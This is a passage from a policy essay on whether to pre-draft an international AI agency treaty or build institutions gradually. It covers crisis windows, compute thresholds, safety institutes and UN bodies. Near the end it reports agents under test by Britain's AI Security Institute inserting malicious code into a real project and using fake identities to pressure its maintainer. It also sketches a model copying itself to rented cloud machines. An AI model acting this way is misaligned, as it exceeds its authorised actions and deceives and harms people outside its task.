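Some advocates had prepared in a different way. One of them wrote a memo for an event in early 2026, urging organisations that work on AI policy to get ready for a "February 2020" moment, when AI would suddenly become the most important issue in politics, as COVID-19 was about to in that month. The writer argued that officials in such a moment have no time to think and fall back on what they already know. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, for example, the American government turned earlier reports on intelligence reform into law. (It also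 chose Iraq as an enemy on the basis of past history, which the memo gives as a warning.)

Each organisation was supposed to pick the one to three crises it thought most likely and write a detailed list of tasks for them, updated twice a year. It would then work backwards from the list to find what it lacked. The example given depended heavily on advocates already knowing officials in Washington and their staff.

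When the writer published the memo after the break-in, they added a note at the top saying that some people had found planning processes inspired by it very helpful in responding to the incident. This is the main claim that advance planning worked, but the evidence for it is weak. The writer was passing on what others had said, and named neither those people nor any decision that the planning had changed. People who have made a plan are also likely to feel that it helped.

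The claim also concerns a contingency plan, the checklist, rather than a blueprint. The checklist may well have saved advocates days or weeks, but it was aimed mainly at Washington, where the administration's position on global governance did not change.

### A partial window

The months after July were only a partial crisis window, because in a full one the governments that can block an institution would at least consider it. The United States publicly refused, and Russia insisted on national control. China was open to UN oversight, but it was promoting its own organisation and distrusted Western-led groups. The governments that asked for an institution were mostly middle powers, and there is little sign that they would have refused to discuss one in June.

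Some opportunity for new policy did open. The US–China channel is a real change for an administration that rejects global rules, even if ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) reported "no major breakthroughs" from the summit. The incidents presumably helped, since the two governments would have had less reason to want a channel for AI incidents without them. But the two leaders were meeting anyway and each needed something to announce, so the visit might have produced some AI dialogue even in a year with fewer incidents. Wallstreetcn's commentator thought that a policy window had opened and that both sides were willing. The checklist's author, by contrast, called the response to the break-in "smaller-scale" and kept telling advocates to prepare for something bigger.

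The steps that required the least came fastest. Governments adopted two treaties within five months of Chernobyl, but by early December 2026, nearly five months after the break-in, they had an unfinished channel and several promises to explore options. Birkland usually looked for effects over about two years, which here would run to the summer of 2028. Britain's G20 presidency and Guterres's deadline both fall within that period.

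## Does the argument for drafting an AI agency before a crisis hold?

Neither of the two full treaty texts visibly shaped the response to the July break-in. Supporters of early drafting can reasonably reply that they were preparing for something worse. Their argument has five premises:

1. Governments will not agree to binding international limits on AI now.
2. A shock may make them willing.
3. They will stay willing for only a short time.
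4. With a text ready, they are more likely to agree, or will agree on something better.
5. Writing the text costs little compared with that gain.

### Chatham House's version

Wilkinson and colleagues published a full version of this argument in March 2026, four months before the break-in. They argue that the United States has no reason to constrain its AI industry by treaty when it can regulate at home, and that China cannot accept verification that gives outsiders access to model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Governments also have less money and expertise than the companies. Industry estimates put the largest cloud companies' capital spending in 2026 at $527 billion, while the European Union set aside €1 billion to enforce its AI Act. Wilkinson and colleagues call preparing for a crisis "explicitly second-best" because they would prefer governments to agree beforehand.

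They set three requirements for an off-the-shelf agreement:

- States must already have settled its scope and function, its main obligations and its technical terms, and have a general idea of how to manage compliance.
- The text must be modular, so that negotiators can choose the parts that fit the crisis, and easy to adapt later.
- The people who carry it out must be ready to use existing enforcement mechanisms, with or without new ones.

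The requirement on scope is hard to meet because states have to agree, not only experts. No government backs Scher and colleagues' draft, and the World AI Cooperation Organization's treaty contains no limits that a crisis could bring into force. Wilkinson and colleagues make the task easier by leaving enforcement, cost-sharing and limits on sovereignty until governments approve the text. But disputes of this kind took up most of the pandemic negotiations, so a text that postpones them leaves governments with the harder part of the work.

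Wilkinson and colleagues also identify four conditions that the response to the 2008 financial crisis met. The crisis harmed all the major powers, suitable institutions already existed, experts understood the causes, and a few officials had enough authority to act quickly. The response to COVID-19 met few of these.

Their remaining case is WannaCry, malicious software that locked users' files and demanded a ransom. In May 2017 it infected more than 200,000 computers in 100 countries within a day, and it cost Britain's health service £92 million. A researcher stopped it by buying a web domain. Britain then centralised its response to cyber crises, but governments agreed on very little internationally. Wilkinson and colleagues attribute this to the lack of any institution with jurisdiction or a ready-made mechanism. That is some evidence for early drafting, though governments may also have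 seen little to negotiate about once the attack had stopped.

The four conditions do not include a ready treaty text, and Wilkinson and colleagues' main example of such a text, the Kigali Amendment, did not follow a shock. Their case studies therefore support preparation in general much more strongly than they support drafting treaties in advance.

### Could governments agree without a crisis?

*Warning shots*, a post written after the break-in for the newsletter The Real AI, disputes that governments need a catastrophe before they will act. Its author has watched concern about AI grow for more than fifteen years, and very fast since the start of 2026. The post adds that job losses could create pressure to stop AI development without any accident. Its main argument is that politicians could wait for a disaster in most other fields because their own lives were not at stake. If they realised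 that a single AI incident could kill everyone, the post argues, they would treat it as seriously as a possible war.

The author's best comparison is with nuclear weapons. Governments understood the danger before anyone had exploded a bomb, and after the war the United States and the Soviet Union both said they wanted disarmament but never agreed on the details. Concern about AI could therefore spread much further without producing a treaty.

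As of December 2026, the premise that governments will not act before a crisis is correct for binding limits on the leading AI developers, because the United States rejects such limits. But the case for drafting early does not depend on this premise, since governments that changed their minds gradually could use a finished text just as well as governments in a panic. The premise is needed only to justify waiting for a crisis before asking governments to act.

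### Would the shock come in time, and would people understand it?

The forum post *Preparing for a warning shot* argues that a dangerous AI now looks more likely to give useful warning than early writers on AI safety often assumed, because AI systems are strong at some tasks and weak at others and may not improve all at once. The July break-in, which was alarming but not catastrophic, supports this.

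It is less certain that a warning would lead to adequate action. *Warning shots for AI existential risk*, a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, lists eight conditions for this to happen. The event has to be likely, early enough, shocking, and sudden and unexpected. People must attribute it to AI and react by turning against further AI development. A well-formed policy response must also be available, and its advocates must be in a position to promote it.

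The post then examines several kinds of disaster. After a pandemic, investigators might never be able to prove that someone had used AI to design the pathogen, and doctors would probably use AI to fight the disease. Successful military uses of AI would make governments want more of it. After an attack on power or water supplies, investigators could probably establish that the attackers had used AI, but governments might respond by buying AI for defence. The post concludes that there may well be no warning that produces an adequate response. It leaves the policy response out of these assessments because that depends little on the type of disaster, but the policy response is also the condition that drafters can do most about.

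Elmore (2025), in *The myth of AI “warning shots” as cavalry*, criticises activists who expect a small disaster to rescue them by proving them right. She founded PauseAI US, which campaigns to pause the development of the most advanced AI. She imagines an AI that runs intensive-care machines and kills several thousand patients. One hospital blames a power cut, another a faulty update, and a victim's family suspects murder. By the time investigators find the real cause, most people have lost interest or made up their minds. Elmore expects most such events to end in "confusion, misattribution, or normalizing the tragedy".

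An AI incident can also look like one company's failure, for which the obvious remedies are better security and perhaps a fine. Wilkinson and colleagues accept that much depends on whether people see an isolated fault or a shared threat, so they recommend joint investigations and practice exercises.

Elmore thinks a warning works if people already know what such an event would mean, recognise it quickly and can see what to do next. *Will there be warning shots?*, from the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, similarly argues that people who stopped the race to superintelligence after a disaster would probably have been worried already. A draft treaty can show officials what to do next, but it doesn't help the public understand the event.

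Even a shock that everyone understands may come too late. In *The Closing Window*, Barnett (2026) lists fifteen ways governments could lose the ability to restrain AI development. He considers five almost impossible to reverse, six difficult to reverse and four reversible. Three of the reversible ones are political: the influence of AI companies, governments' refusal to allow international verification, and weak enforcement. A shock could change all three, but it could not undo the five he considers almost impossible to reverse. Those are technical and include more efficient training methods and the existence of a catastrophically dangerous model.

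A company may need 10,000 to 100,000 chips to train an advanced model but only a few to run it. The weights of the leading open models take up about one terabyte, which fits on an ordinary disk, so other governments could hardly verify that a company had deleted every copy. If such a model caused the crisis, governments might finally limit training at a point when they needed to control every small cluster able to run the model. Barnett works at the institute that produced Scher and colleagues' draft, and his ratings are judgements rather than measurements. But the argument that a shock can remove political obstacles but not technical ones doesn't depend on the exact ratings.

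A shock may therefore make agreement possible, but advocates of early drafting shouldn't count on one.

### How short is the opening?

The historical cases do not show that governments generally stop listening soon after a crisis. Governments adopted the Chernobyl conventions in five months but were still negotiating over COVID-19 after five years. AI may also cause several incidents, in which case specialists could write a text after one and have it ready for the next.

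AI does give governments a different reason to hurry. The technical obstacles Barnett describes grow even when politicians aren't paying attention, so a limit that inspectors could enforce this year may be unenforceable in three years. The time a draft saves could therefore be valuable even if public concern lasts for a decade.

### A crisis that doesn't fit the draft

From 2008 to 2020, an influenza pandemic topped the British government's risk register. *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (Mengesha, Collins and colleagues, 2026) points out that the preparations did not anticipate a disease, like COVID-19, that people without symptoms could spread. A treaty written for an AI that escapes human control might similarly be of little use after an attack with an AI-designed pathogen.

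Wilkinson and colleagues recommend modular texts to deal with this. Mengesha and colleagues propose capability-based planning, which defence planners already use. Officials consider a wide range of possible crises and ask what a government would have to be able to do in each, without guessing which is most likely. For example, if an unreleased model copied itself to rented cloud computers, someone would have to detect it, and one agency would have to take charge and have the legal power to make the cloud company shut the machines down. Abilities that are useful in many scenarios are worth building even if no one knows which crisis will occur.

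Mengesha and colleagues assessed which capabilities would help a government in 28 scenarios covering loss of control, concentration of power, biological threats and cyberattacks. They listed 65 capabilities but had time to rate only 13, with at most two ratings of each, and they treat the results as illustrations. By most measures, the most widely useful capabilities were mobilising institutions and acting jointly with other countries. When they counted only capabilities that would decisively alter the outcome, containing a system already in use came first, qualifying in 32% of scenarios, compared with 4% for mobilising institutions. They judged that a government could improvise only one of the 13 during a crisis.

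The study is about national governments, but it suggests how to divide up an international text. Rules for calling meetings, sharing information and acting together would be useful in almost any crisis, so they belong in the core. Powers to contain a particular threat could go into separate modules, which governments would adopt as needed.

Planning this way has its own weaknesses. Lists of scenarios go out of date. In the mid-2000s, 12 of the 15 US national planning scenarios involved terrorism, and they influenced American preparations long after the threats had changed. Modules also let governments appear to agree while intending to adopt different parts. The objection is therefore strong against a draft built around one kind of accident, but much weaker against a short core text with optional additions.

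### Limits that go out of date

Technical limits are the part of a draft most likely to become useless while it waits. As training methods become more efficient, governments would have to keep lowering Scher and colleagues' ceiling of 10²⁴ operations to keep the same abilities out of reach:

new ceiling = 10²⁴ ÷ gᵗ

Here t is the number of years since the draft, and g is the factor by which the computing needed falls each year. Barnett cites estimates of g from 3 to 60. Sixteen H100 chips are the largest cluster that Scher and colleagues would leave unmonitored, and the table also shows how long such a cluster would take to reach each ceiling.

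| Delay before adoption | Ceiling if g = 3 | Time on sixteen chips | Ceiling if g = 60 | Time on sixteen chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 3.3 × 10²³ | 8 months | 1.7 × 10²² | 12 days |
| 2 years | 1.1 × 10²³ | 12 weeks | 2.8 × 10²⁰ | 5 hours |
| 3 years | 3.7 × 10²² | 4 weeks | 4.6 × 10¹⁸ | 5 minutes |

The calculation assumes a steady rate, and a sixtyfold improvement may not continue for three years. But even at the slowest rate, after two years a small hidden cluster could do in twelve weeks the work that originally took it two years.

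Drafters also disagree on the starting point. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for international AI agreements. The strict training limits in existing proposals range from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ operations, a thousandfold difference.

Counting only training leaves another gap, because computing used at inference, when the model is answering, can also raise its ability. According to *Beyond Training* (2026), every existing legal threshold of this kind applies only to training. A model might need 10²⁶ operations of training to reach some level of ability if it answers in a single pass, but only 10²⁴ if it can reason at length or try many answers. A developer could therefore stay at Scher and colleagues' ceiling and still match a model trained with a hundred times more computing. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) quotes the researcher Sara Hooker,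 who calls fixed thresholds "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk".

An outdated limit damages some parts of an agreement more than others. Koopmanschap and Barten think inspectors could still watch the chips in declared facilities and track new ones as factories make them. The search for hidden chips would fail first. Satellites reliably find sites that use more than 10 megawatts, enough for about 10,000 H100s, but may miss smaller ones. The research group Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million advanced AI chips to the companies that own them. Its search for the largest data centres found the buildings that house 15% of the chips.

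The usual reply is to make the number easy to change. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) recommends the EU AI Act's method, which lets the European Commission update thresholds without a full vote in Parliament. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) describes how governments could set conditions in advance for raising a cap on computing. The technical body proposed by Scher and colleagues would study permitted medium-sized training runs, partly to learn how fast methods were improving and adjust the limits.

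These proposals solve the drafting problem but make the political one harder. A body that can lower the ceiling can ban work that governments thought they had allowed. At Bretton Woods, the United States kept the power to block any change in quotas, and large AI powers would presumably want something similar. Drafters can still work now on who may change a limit, because that will matter whatever the limit is. Unlike the consultants who relied on denaturing in 1946, they also know beforehand which part of their text will go out of date.

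### Other people's plans

A crisis can help a group whose aim differs from that of the advocates of early drafting, who tend to imagine that their own text will be the one ready when the crisis comes. *Lessons from the Iraq War for AI policy* (Buck, 2025) describes such a case. From 1997, an American think tank, the Project for the New American Century, campaigned for a change of government in Iraq. George W. Bush ran for president as an opponent of nation-building, and his senior advisers disagreed about foreign policy. Buck sees no chance that the Bush administration would have invaded Iraq without the attacks of 11 September 2001.

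Iraq had no part in those attacks, but they seemed to confirm the view of officials who already considered hostile states a danger. Those officials could now argue that terrorists might get weapons of mass destruction from Iraq. Buck stresses that the demand for war came from this elite, not the public. American troops invaded in 2003 and found no such weapons, and the occupation went badly enough to harm the careers of politicians who had supported the war.

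Buck's two lessons for AI are that a disaster may lead to a response that has little to do with its cause, and that the people it brings to power may make bad decisions or carry them out badly. For example, a serious case of misuse might strengthen people who mainly fear an AI takeover, or just as easily those who want to develop AI faster as a defence. Buck admits to having read only a little about the war, so this is an analogy and not a historical study.

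The case also weakens the claim that a detailed text gives its authors an advantage. The State Department's Future of Iraq plans, mentioned in one reply to Buck, were studies of how the country might be run after Saddam Hussein. The officials running the occupation made little use of them. The campaign for invasion had a simple aim and supporters in high office, while the detailed plans came from a department that had lost influence. The Acheson–Lilienthal consultants lost control of their plan in a similar way.

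If rivals will have a plan ready anyway, that is a reason to draft an alternative. But the drafters need allies who will be in office when the crisis comes, and should expect those allies to change the draft.

### States absent from the drafting

Wilkinson and colleagues warn that countries excluded from the negotiations after 2008 had rules imposed on them. This was possible in finance because those countries could not block the new rules. Most delegations at Bretton Woods had little say either, but they signed because they wanted access to the Fund's money. A state's absence from the drafting matters most if that state can prevent the agreement from working and would gain little by joining.

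In AI, China clearly fits the first part of that description, and Russia might shelter developers who wanted to avoid the rules. Vadim Kozyulin of the Russian foreign ministry's Diplomatic Academy told the news site Lenta.ru in October 2026 that an AI agency like the IAEA was unlikely. He said verifying a comprehensive ban was "practically impossible", because states keep advanced work secret and the technology has many users and both civilian and military purposes. He was speaking as an analyst, not for his government. He did not object that other countries had written the proposals, so inviting Russia to help draft them would not by itself answer him.

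Joint drafting would still help reveal such objections early. Wilkinson and colleagues suggest informal talks like those over the Kigali Amendment, and see the UN's Global Dialogue on AI as a possible setting. Scientists from the United States, China and elsewhere have discussed AI risks in the International Dialogues on AI Safety since 2023. A text from a group like that would have a better chance of being accepted in Beijing than one from a single Californian institute. But a government that expected to win the race would still have a reason to refuse either text.

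### What drafting costs

Even a small chance of success could justify the money. The expected benefit is roughly:

P(shock in time) × P(the necessary governments will negotiate) × increase in P(agreement) × value of the agreement

Suppose these probabilities are 20%, 25% and 2 percentage points. Multiplied together, they give a one in a thousand chance that the draft makes the difference. If the draft cost $5 million to write, it would be worth paying for as long as the agreement was worth more than $5 billion. That $5 billion is less than 1% of what the largest cloud companies were due to invest in 2026. The probabilities and the drafting cost are invented, but even if together they were ten times less favourable, someone could reasonably decide to pay for the draft.

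The calculation assumes that the draft improves the outcome. If governments in a hurry adopted a badly designed voting rule or a harmful limit because it was already written, the third term would be a loss, and the same small probabilities would apply to it. It is therefore worth spending more on criticizing and revising a draft than on producing one quickly.

The time drafting takes from the few people able to do it may matter more than the money. Elmore objects most strongly to activists who put off persuading people because they expect a disaster to do it for them. She thinks the support they gain from a warning will be proportional to the work they did before it. In a comment on Elmore's post, Stefan Torges replies that shocks do sometimes create critical junctures, but he agrees that using them takes a lot of groundwork. Both positions are objections to writing a treaty instead of winning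 support for it, not to writing one at all. A small team drafting alone mostly produces a document, but bringing in officials and scientists from several countries also builds some support.

The premises that governments reject binding limits now and that drafting takes few resources both hold. A shock may change governments' minds, but that is only a possibility, and the opening that follows is not always short. The claim that a ready text improves the outcome is the weakest as usually stated. It is plausible for a short text that fixes procedures, leaves the numbers open to revision and has supporters in the governments that could block it. Neither of the two full texts available in 2026 meets that description.

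## Is it better to build AI institutions step by step, or can both be done?

People who favour building step by step want governments to create modest bodies now rather than start with a treaty text. These bodies would have tasks that few have much reason to refuse, and governments would extend them later.

### The case for building first

An international AI agency would need staff who can test an advanced model, tests that several countries accept, and officials who trust each other enough to pass on bad news. These take years to develop, so governments can't put them in place in the month after an accident.

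In *Radical Optionality*, Winter and Bullock assume these long lead times when they advise governments. They recommend that governments hold off on heavy regulation but collect information from AI companies, protect employees who report dangers, open secure channels to allies, and write legal definitions that officials can update quickly. They expect this to cost taxpayers something and companies almost nothing. They warn that if governments begin only once the risks are unmistakable, "the decisive window for proportionate action will likely have closed". Their essay is mostly about national governments. An international body would presumably need even longer, because its staff would also have to work across different secrecy laws.

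Existing bodies also tend to grow after a shock. Governments gave the IAEA new duties after Chernobyl, and turned a small forum into the Financial Stability Board after Lehman Brothers failed. Britain did something similar on 23 October 2026, three months after the Hugging Face break-in, when it announced an extra £120 million for its AI Security Institute, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*. It also promised £100 million for a new AI biosecurity laboratory. The break-in was probably not the only reason, since HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) presented the package as help for British AI firms as well as protection from threats.

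COVID-19 fits this view poorly. The World Health Organization had a large staff and decades of experience, yet governments still took more than five years to reach an incomplete agreement. When a body already exists, governments don't have to set one up, but they still have to agree on who pays and who shares what.

### The institutes and their network

Britain founded the first AI safety institute in November 2023 and has since renamed it the AI Security Institute. It is a directorate of the science ministry, and Lawfare put its budget at £100 million before the October announcement. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) credits it with finding dozens of vulnerabilities in advanced models before their release and with attracting skilled people for less than industry pays. Several other national institutes use its free testing software, Inspect,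 which makes results easier to compare and saves a new institute from writing its own software.

The institute has no legal power to make a company hand over a model. In September 2026 the White House asked the leading American companies to withhold new models from the British testers until US agencies had finished their own reviews. Access resumed after 17 days, but Cavanaugh and Camilleri conclude that the institute can no longer count on it.

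Germany decided in June 2026 to create an AI security institute, but by September it had not settled where to put it or which authority would act if its researchers found something dangerous. *What Germany's AI Security Institute Could Learn From Other Countries* (Wählisch, 2026) lists comparable institutes in Australia, Canada, France, India, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea and the United States, as well as the European Union's own.

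All of the established institutes except India's belong to a network that governments launched in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. After a meeting in San Diego in December 2025, the members renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* attributes the new name to long-term priorities and the pace of AI development. Britain became the network's coordinator.

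The Trump administration had already dropped "safety" from the American member's name in 2025, when it turned the US AI Safety Institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation and gave more weight to national security and American competitiveness. The centre's parent agency, NIST (2026), wrote that it would "continue to advocate for U.S. interests" in the network's discussions.

The network now works mainly on the science of testing. Its members met in Seoul in July 2026, around the time they finished their first shared guide, according to the AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). The guide covers automated tests of language models, and the members plan to turn to AI agents next. China is not a member.

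### A panel and a yearly meeting at the UN

The UN General Assembly created a scientific panel and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance by consensus on 26 August 2025. The Secretary-General picked the panel's 40 members from more than 2,600 applicants. They write an annual report on AI's opportunities, risks and effects, and can add short briefs on urgent subjects. The UN describes the panel as an early-warning system. Its mandate excludes military uses of AI, and it cannot set or enforce rules. The Dialogue brings together governments, companies, researchers and campaigners for up to two days a year, and also has no regulatory powers.

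Neither body received its own budget. *UNGA adopts terms of reference for AI Scientific Panel and Global Dialogue* (2025), from CADE, a civil-society project on digital policy, reports that the Assembly asked the Secretary-General to staff both "within existing resources and mandates". The Assembly also invited voluntary contributions for expenses such as travel from poorer countries. A UN technology office runs the panel's secretariat with help from two other agencies.

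The consensus ended in February 2026, when the United States demanded a recorded vote on the panel's members and called both bodies a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence". It lost by 117 votes to 2, and only Paraguay voted with it, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members* (2026). The members' terms run until February 2029.

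The first Dialogue took place in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026, with more than 3,000 participants and delegations from 163 countries (CADE, *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs' Summary finally published*, 2026). The co-chairs' summary (United Nations, *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*) lists points on which views had converged, including the need to invest in infrastructure and skills, respect human rights and protect children, but these fall far short of limits on advanced models.

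The next Dialogue is due in New York on 3 and 4 May 2027. The Center on International Cooperation's *Connecting the IISP-AI to the Second Global Dialogue on AI* (2026) notes that the first co-chairs found views still divided on the "scope, priorities and institutional forms" of AI governance. Their successors, from Saint Kitts and Nevis and South Korea, must consult governments and agree on "common understandings" before a UN review in September 2027. The Assembly can also decide at that review whether the panel and the Dialogue continue on their present terms.

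### Belfield's five phases

In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (dated September 2024, online July 2025), the Cambridge researcher Belfield explains how bodies like these might grow into an International AI Agency. The agency would have the same three tasks as the IAEA: setting standards, checking that members meet them, and spreading the benefits of the technology. Belfield doesn't draft a charter for the agency but proposes five phases for building it.

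| Phase | What Belfield proposed | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Test models | Institutes evaluate the GPT-5 generation of models during 2025 | Largely done, but access to models depends on companies and the White House |
| 2. Develop the network | Institutes share data and plans securely, and do research and testing together | Partly done: ten members and one shared guide |
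| 3. Develop safeguards | AI summits define levels of risk and bring national rules into line | Early: governments still promise a common framework for evaluation |
| 4. Monitor compliance | Compare companies' conduct with their promises and the rules; try remote checks on chips | Outside the mandates of the network and the UN bodies |
| 5. Inspect | Trial audits of large data centres | Outside the same mandates |

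Belfield expects each phase to create pressure for the next. Once several institutes test the same models, companies will want them to ask for the same information in the same way. Governments will want to know that other countries aren't attracting business with looser rules. If the institutes agree on the steps of a good test and their governments write those steps into national law, they have an international standard without negotiating a treaty. An agency could then check whether countries follow it.

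For countries that remain reluctant, he adds a separate Secure Chips Agreement. Its members would sell large quantities of the most advanced AI chips only to countries that met the agency's standards. He thinks this would be easier to enforce than controls on nuclear exports. Each controlled nuclear good has 6 to 59 manufacturers worldwide, while many steps in making AI chips have one to three.

Belfield thinks the agency would probably start without China, because of general rivalry with the United States, Chinese anger at American export controls, and fear of espionage. Scher and colleagues' agreement, by contrast, begins with a bargain between the two countries. An agency of American allies could still train inspectors and show that its methods work, but it could not assure anyone that China was restraining its AI development.

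Progress has been uneven. The British and American institutes had agreed to share information, and Belfield imagined institutes telling each other when a company planned to begin training a model. But in September 2026 the White House would not let British testers see even finished models until its own agencies had reviewed them. In the third phase, governments at the 2024 summit in Seoul planned to propose risk thresholds by the next summit, in France, but the Paris Declaration of November 2026 still left safety standards to national authorities.

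Belfield also counted on an American executive order that made companies report very large training runs, but President Trump revoked it in January 2025. In the two years since he wrote the paper, governments have completed the easiest parts of his plan, perhaps one and a half of its five phases.

### Are small steps too slow, or too weak?

Belfield himself says the whole path may take years or decades. By his count, the IAEA took thirteen years from its founding to agree on its model for inspections, in the early 1970s. On the same timetable, a network that began in 2024 would agree on inspections in 2037.

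The network took 20 months to produce its first guide. Even at the slowest rate Barnett cites, the computing needed for a given level of ability fell about sixfold in that time:

3^(20/12) ≈ 6.2

The guide also covers language models in general, while the incidents of July 2026 involved agents. Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026) reports the panel's warning about the underlying problem, which is that policymakers need evidence to govern AI but may not get clear evidence until it is too late to use it.

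Advocates of building can reply that the slowness is a reason to start at once, and that a body that already exists can move quickly. The panel published a brief on the Hugging Face break-in within about two months. It had gone from agreement in principle to a first meeting in about eighteen months, without a crisis to hurry governments. These are good arguments against waiting, but they are much weaker if a serious crisis comes in the next few years, because the parts of an agency that restrain anybody come last in Belfield's sequence.

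A body that starts weak may also stay weak. GATT remained a provisional agreement for nearly half a century. The UN resolution became weaker as governments negotiated it in 2025. CADE records that a June draft would have led to a General Assembly resolution on AI governance. By July the planned outcome had become a negotiated declaration, and by August it was "common understandings" that feed into a review.

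Weak institutes can even do some harm. Wählisch notes that a company can mention government testing in its own reports without revealing what the testers found or whether they thought its response was adequate. An institute that criticises the company too forcefully may lose access to its next model. The public might therefore take comfort from tests that changed nothing. Scientific panels have a related problem, because governments want advice that fits political realities while scientists need freedom from political influence. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN’s AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* (2026) warns that institutions which lose this balance "lose authority and wither".

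The IAEA is the usual counterexample. Its first safeguards covered only research reactors and small power reactors, and it now carries out intrusive inspections in most of the world. Belfield presents this as gradual growth, but it is equally an example of an existing body gaining power through a new text that somebody had to write. About a decade after the IAEA's founding, governments negotiated the nuclear non-proliferation treaty, which allowed exports of nuclear material only to countries that complied with the IAEA's safeguards. The model inspection agreement came after that treaty.

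### Too many forums

Several forums and institutions already work on AI governance. The Center on International Cooperation's *The UN Has Built a Universal Forum for AI Governance* (2026) lists the G7's Hiroshima process, the OECD's work and the summits in Britain, South Korea, France and India. Governments have since added the World AI Cooperation Organization, the Paris Declaration and a channel between Washington and Beijing. *A Defining Moment for the United Nations and the Future of AI* (Hickok, Rotenberg and colleagues, 2026) reports that at the Geneva Dialogue alone, António Guterres announced a fund for AI, a network for building skills, a pledge on child safety and an initiative on environmental transparency.

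However, the main powers support different forums. The United States belongs to the institutes' network but opposes the UN panel. China supports the panel and founded the World AI Cooperation Organization, but does not belong to the network. A government that dislikes the demands of one forum can say it prefers another. The Dialogue is open to everyone, and the Center on International Cooperation acknowledges that this makes it hard for countries to agree on more than the lowest common denominator.

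Having several forums does provide some insurance. When the Trump administration changed the American institute's priorities, the British institute kept its own. The forums also do different work, and deciding how to score a test of hacking skills doesn't require 163 delegations.

In January 2026 the Center on International Cooperation proposed bringing the scattered AI initiatives into a single framework instrument, with annexes for governments to negotiate. The instrument would cover scientific capacity and the testing of advanced models, wider access to the technology, and compatibility between national rules. The proposal is a plan for a draft, although the draft's contents would come from existing bodies.

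### What can be drafted and what has to be practised

Some parts of an agency work much the same way on paper as in practice, so people can check them before it exists. A lawyer can apply a voting rule to past disputes and see who would have won. The text of Scher and colleagues' agreement, for example, shows that the United States or China could block an inspection of its own territory. Lawyers can also check the agency's legal form, the number of ratifications it needs, and who may change a technical limit.

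Triggers also belong in this group. A drafter can propose which incidents a government must report, within how many hours, and who may call an emergency meeting. The United States and China announced their incident channel without publicly specifying which incidents must be reported or how quickly. A few people could draft possible rules for both in weeks.

Measurement is different, because a model's score depends on how people test it. Testers decide what instructions and tools the model gets, how long it may reason, how many attempts count and how to mark the answers. They call the effort to bring out its best performance elicitation. Suppose a treaty banned the release of any model that could complete half of a list of hacking tasks. If one institute allowed a single attempt at each task and measured 40%, and another allowed ten and measured 60%, the same model would be legal in one country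 and banned in the other. (These figures are invented.)

The network's guide is meant to prevent this, with advice on test settings, scoring, elicitation and record-keeping. The network's members are still working out how to test a complete AI system, with its tools and safeguards, rather than the model alone. They also have to decide how much to publish. The Canadian institute has argued for as much openness as possible, except where details would help people misuse a model or let developers train it on the test. A treaty could require "agreed tests" today, but testers would still have to create them.

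Inspection needs practice as well. Belfield suggests that inspectors might check only randomly chosen chips for signs of tampering with their monitoring features. This should protect trade secrets, which the American drug industry cited when it lobbied against inspections under the Biological Weapons Convention in the 1990s. Another check sends a coded challenge to a chip and times the reply, which takes longer if somebody has moved the chip to another continent. Engineers can describe both methods in an annex, but only trials in working data centres would show how often they fail and how easily an owner can fool them.

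Britain's institute learned about its own procedures in this way in July 2026, when agents it was testing took unauthorised actions on the live internet. This incident was separate from the Hugging Face break-in. Wählisch says one agent tried to insert malicious code into a real software project and used fake identities to press the project's maintainer to approve it. The institute had deliberately given the agent internet access and had not actively monitored it. The institute then disclosed the incident and set out to change its testing practices. A rule requiring constant monitoring is easy to write, but an institute also needs people who can recognise a dangerous action in time to stop it.

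Confidence in inspectors takes the longest to build, because a government will hesitate to act on their reports unless earlier ones have been accurate and the inspectors have kept the secrets they learned. The 17-day interruption shows that even Britain and the United States are still far from having that confidence.

Limits on training need both kinds of work, because testers have to find out what each limit should be and when it is out of date.

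### How much does a draft add?

If an agency needs both a draft and practical preparation, the draft's value depends on how much of the practical work others have done. The following invented numbers are the chances that governments reach a sound agreement in a crisis.

| | No draft | Draft ready |
|---|---|---|
| No working bodies | 5% | 10% |
| Working bodies | 15% | 35% |

Without working bodies, a draft adds 5 percentage points. With them it adds 20. The working bodies likewise add 10 points without a draft and 25 with one. A simple measure of how far the two help each other is:

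35 − 10 − 15 + 5 = 15 points

A positive result means the treaty draft and the institutes are complements, so each is worth more when the other exists. Someone could reasonably think a draft is nearly useless today and still want one ready by the time the institutes can carry it out. Training staff takes longer than drafting a treaty, so work on the institutes would have to start first, or at least at the same time.

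The network's guide is a small example of step-by-step work and a ready-made draft being used together. It builds on a publication by NIST, which had released draft practices for public comment in early 2026, and the network gave other countries' testers a place to agree on a common version. The example also suggests that whoever brings the first text has an advantage, as White's Treasury did.

The numbers could come out differently. After Chernobyl, experts meeting at the IAEA agreed on two treaty texts in under four weeks. If experienced AI testers and lawyers could do the same, an early draft would save little. Suppose that having both gives a 17% chance instead of 35%. The draft then adds only 2 points where working bodies exist, and the measure becomes negative:

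17 − 10 − 15 + 5 = −3 points

Building institutions step by step and drafting a blueprint are now substitutes, and it makes sense to build the institutions and write a draft only if it takes very little work. That seems more likely for a simple duty to report incidents than for an agency with inspectors. The Chernobyl treaties drew on existing guidelines and required little of governments, whereas the British and American experts needed about ten months to agree on the outline of the International Monetary Fund.

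A shortage of experts changes the advice again. Suppose there is one team, and that it is certain to finish either task in time if everyone works on it. If the team divides, each task has a chance of being ready equal to the share of people working on it, independently of the other. With a share x on the draft, the chance of a sound agreement, in per cent, is:

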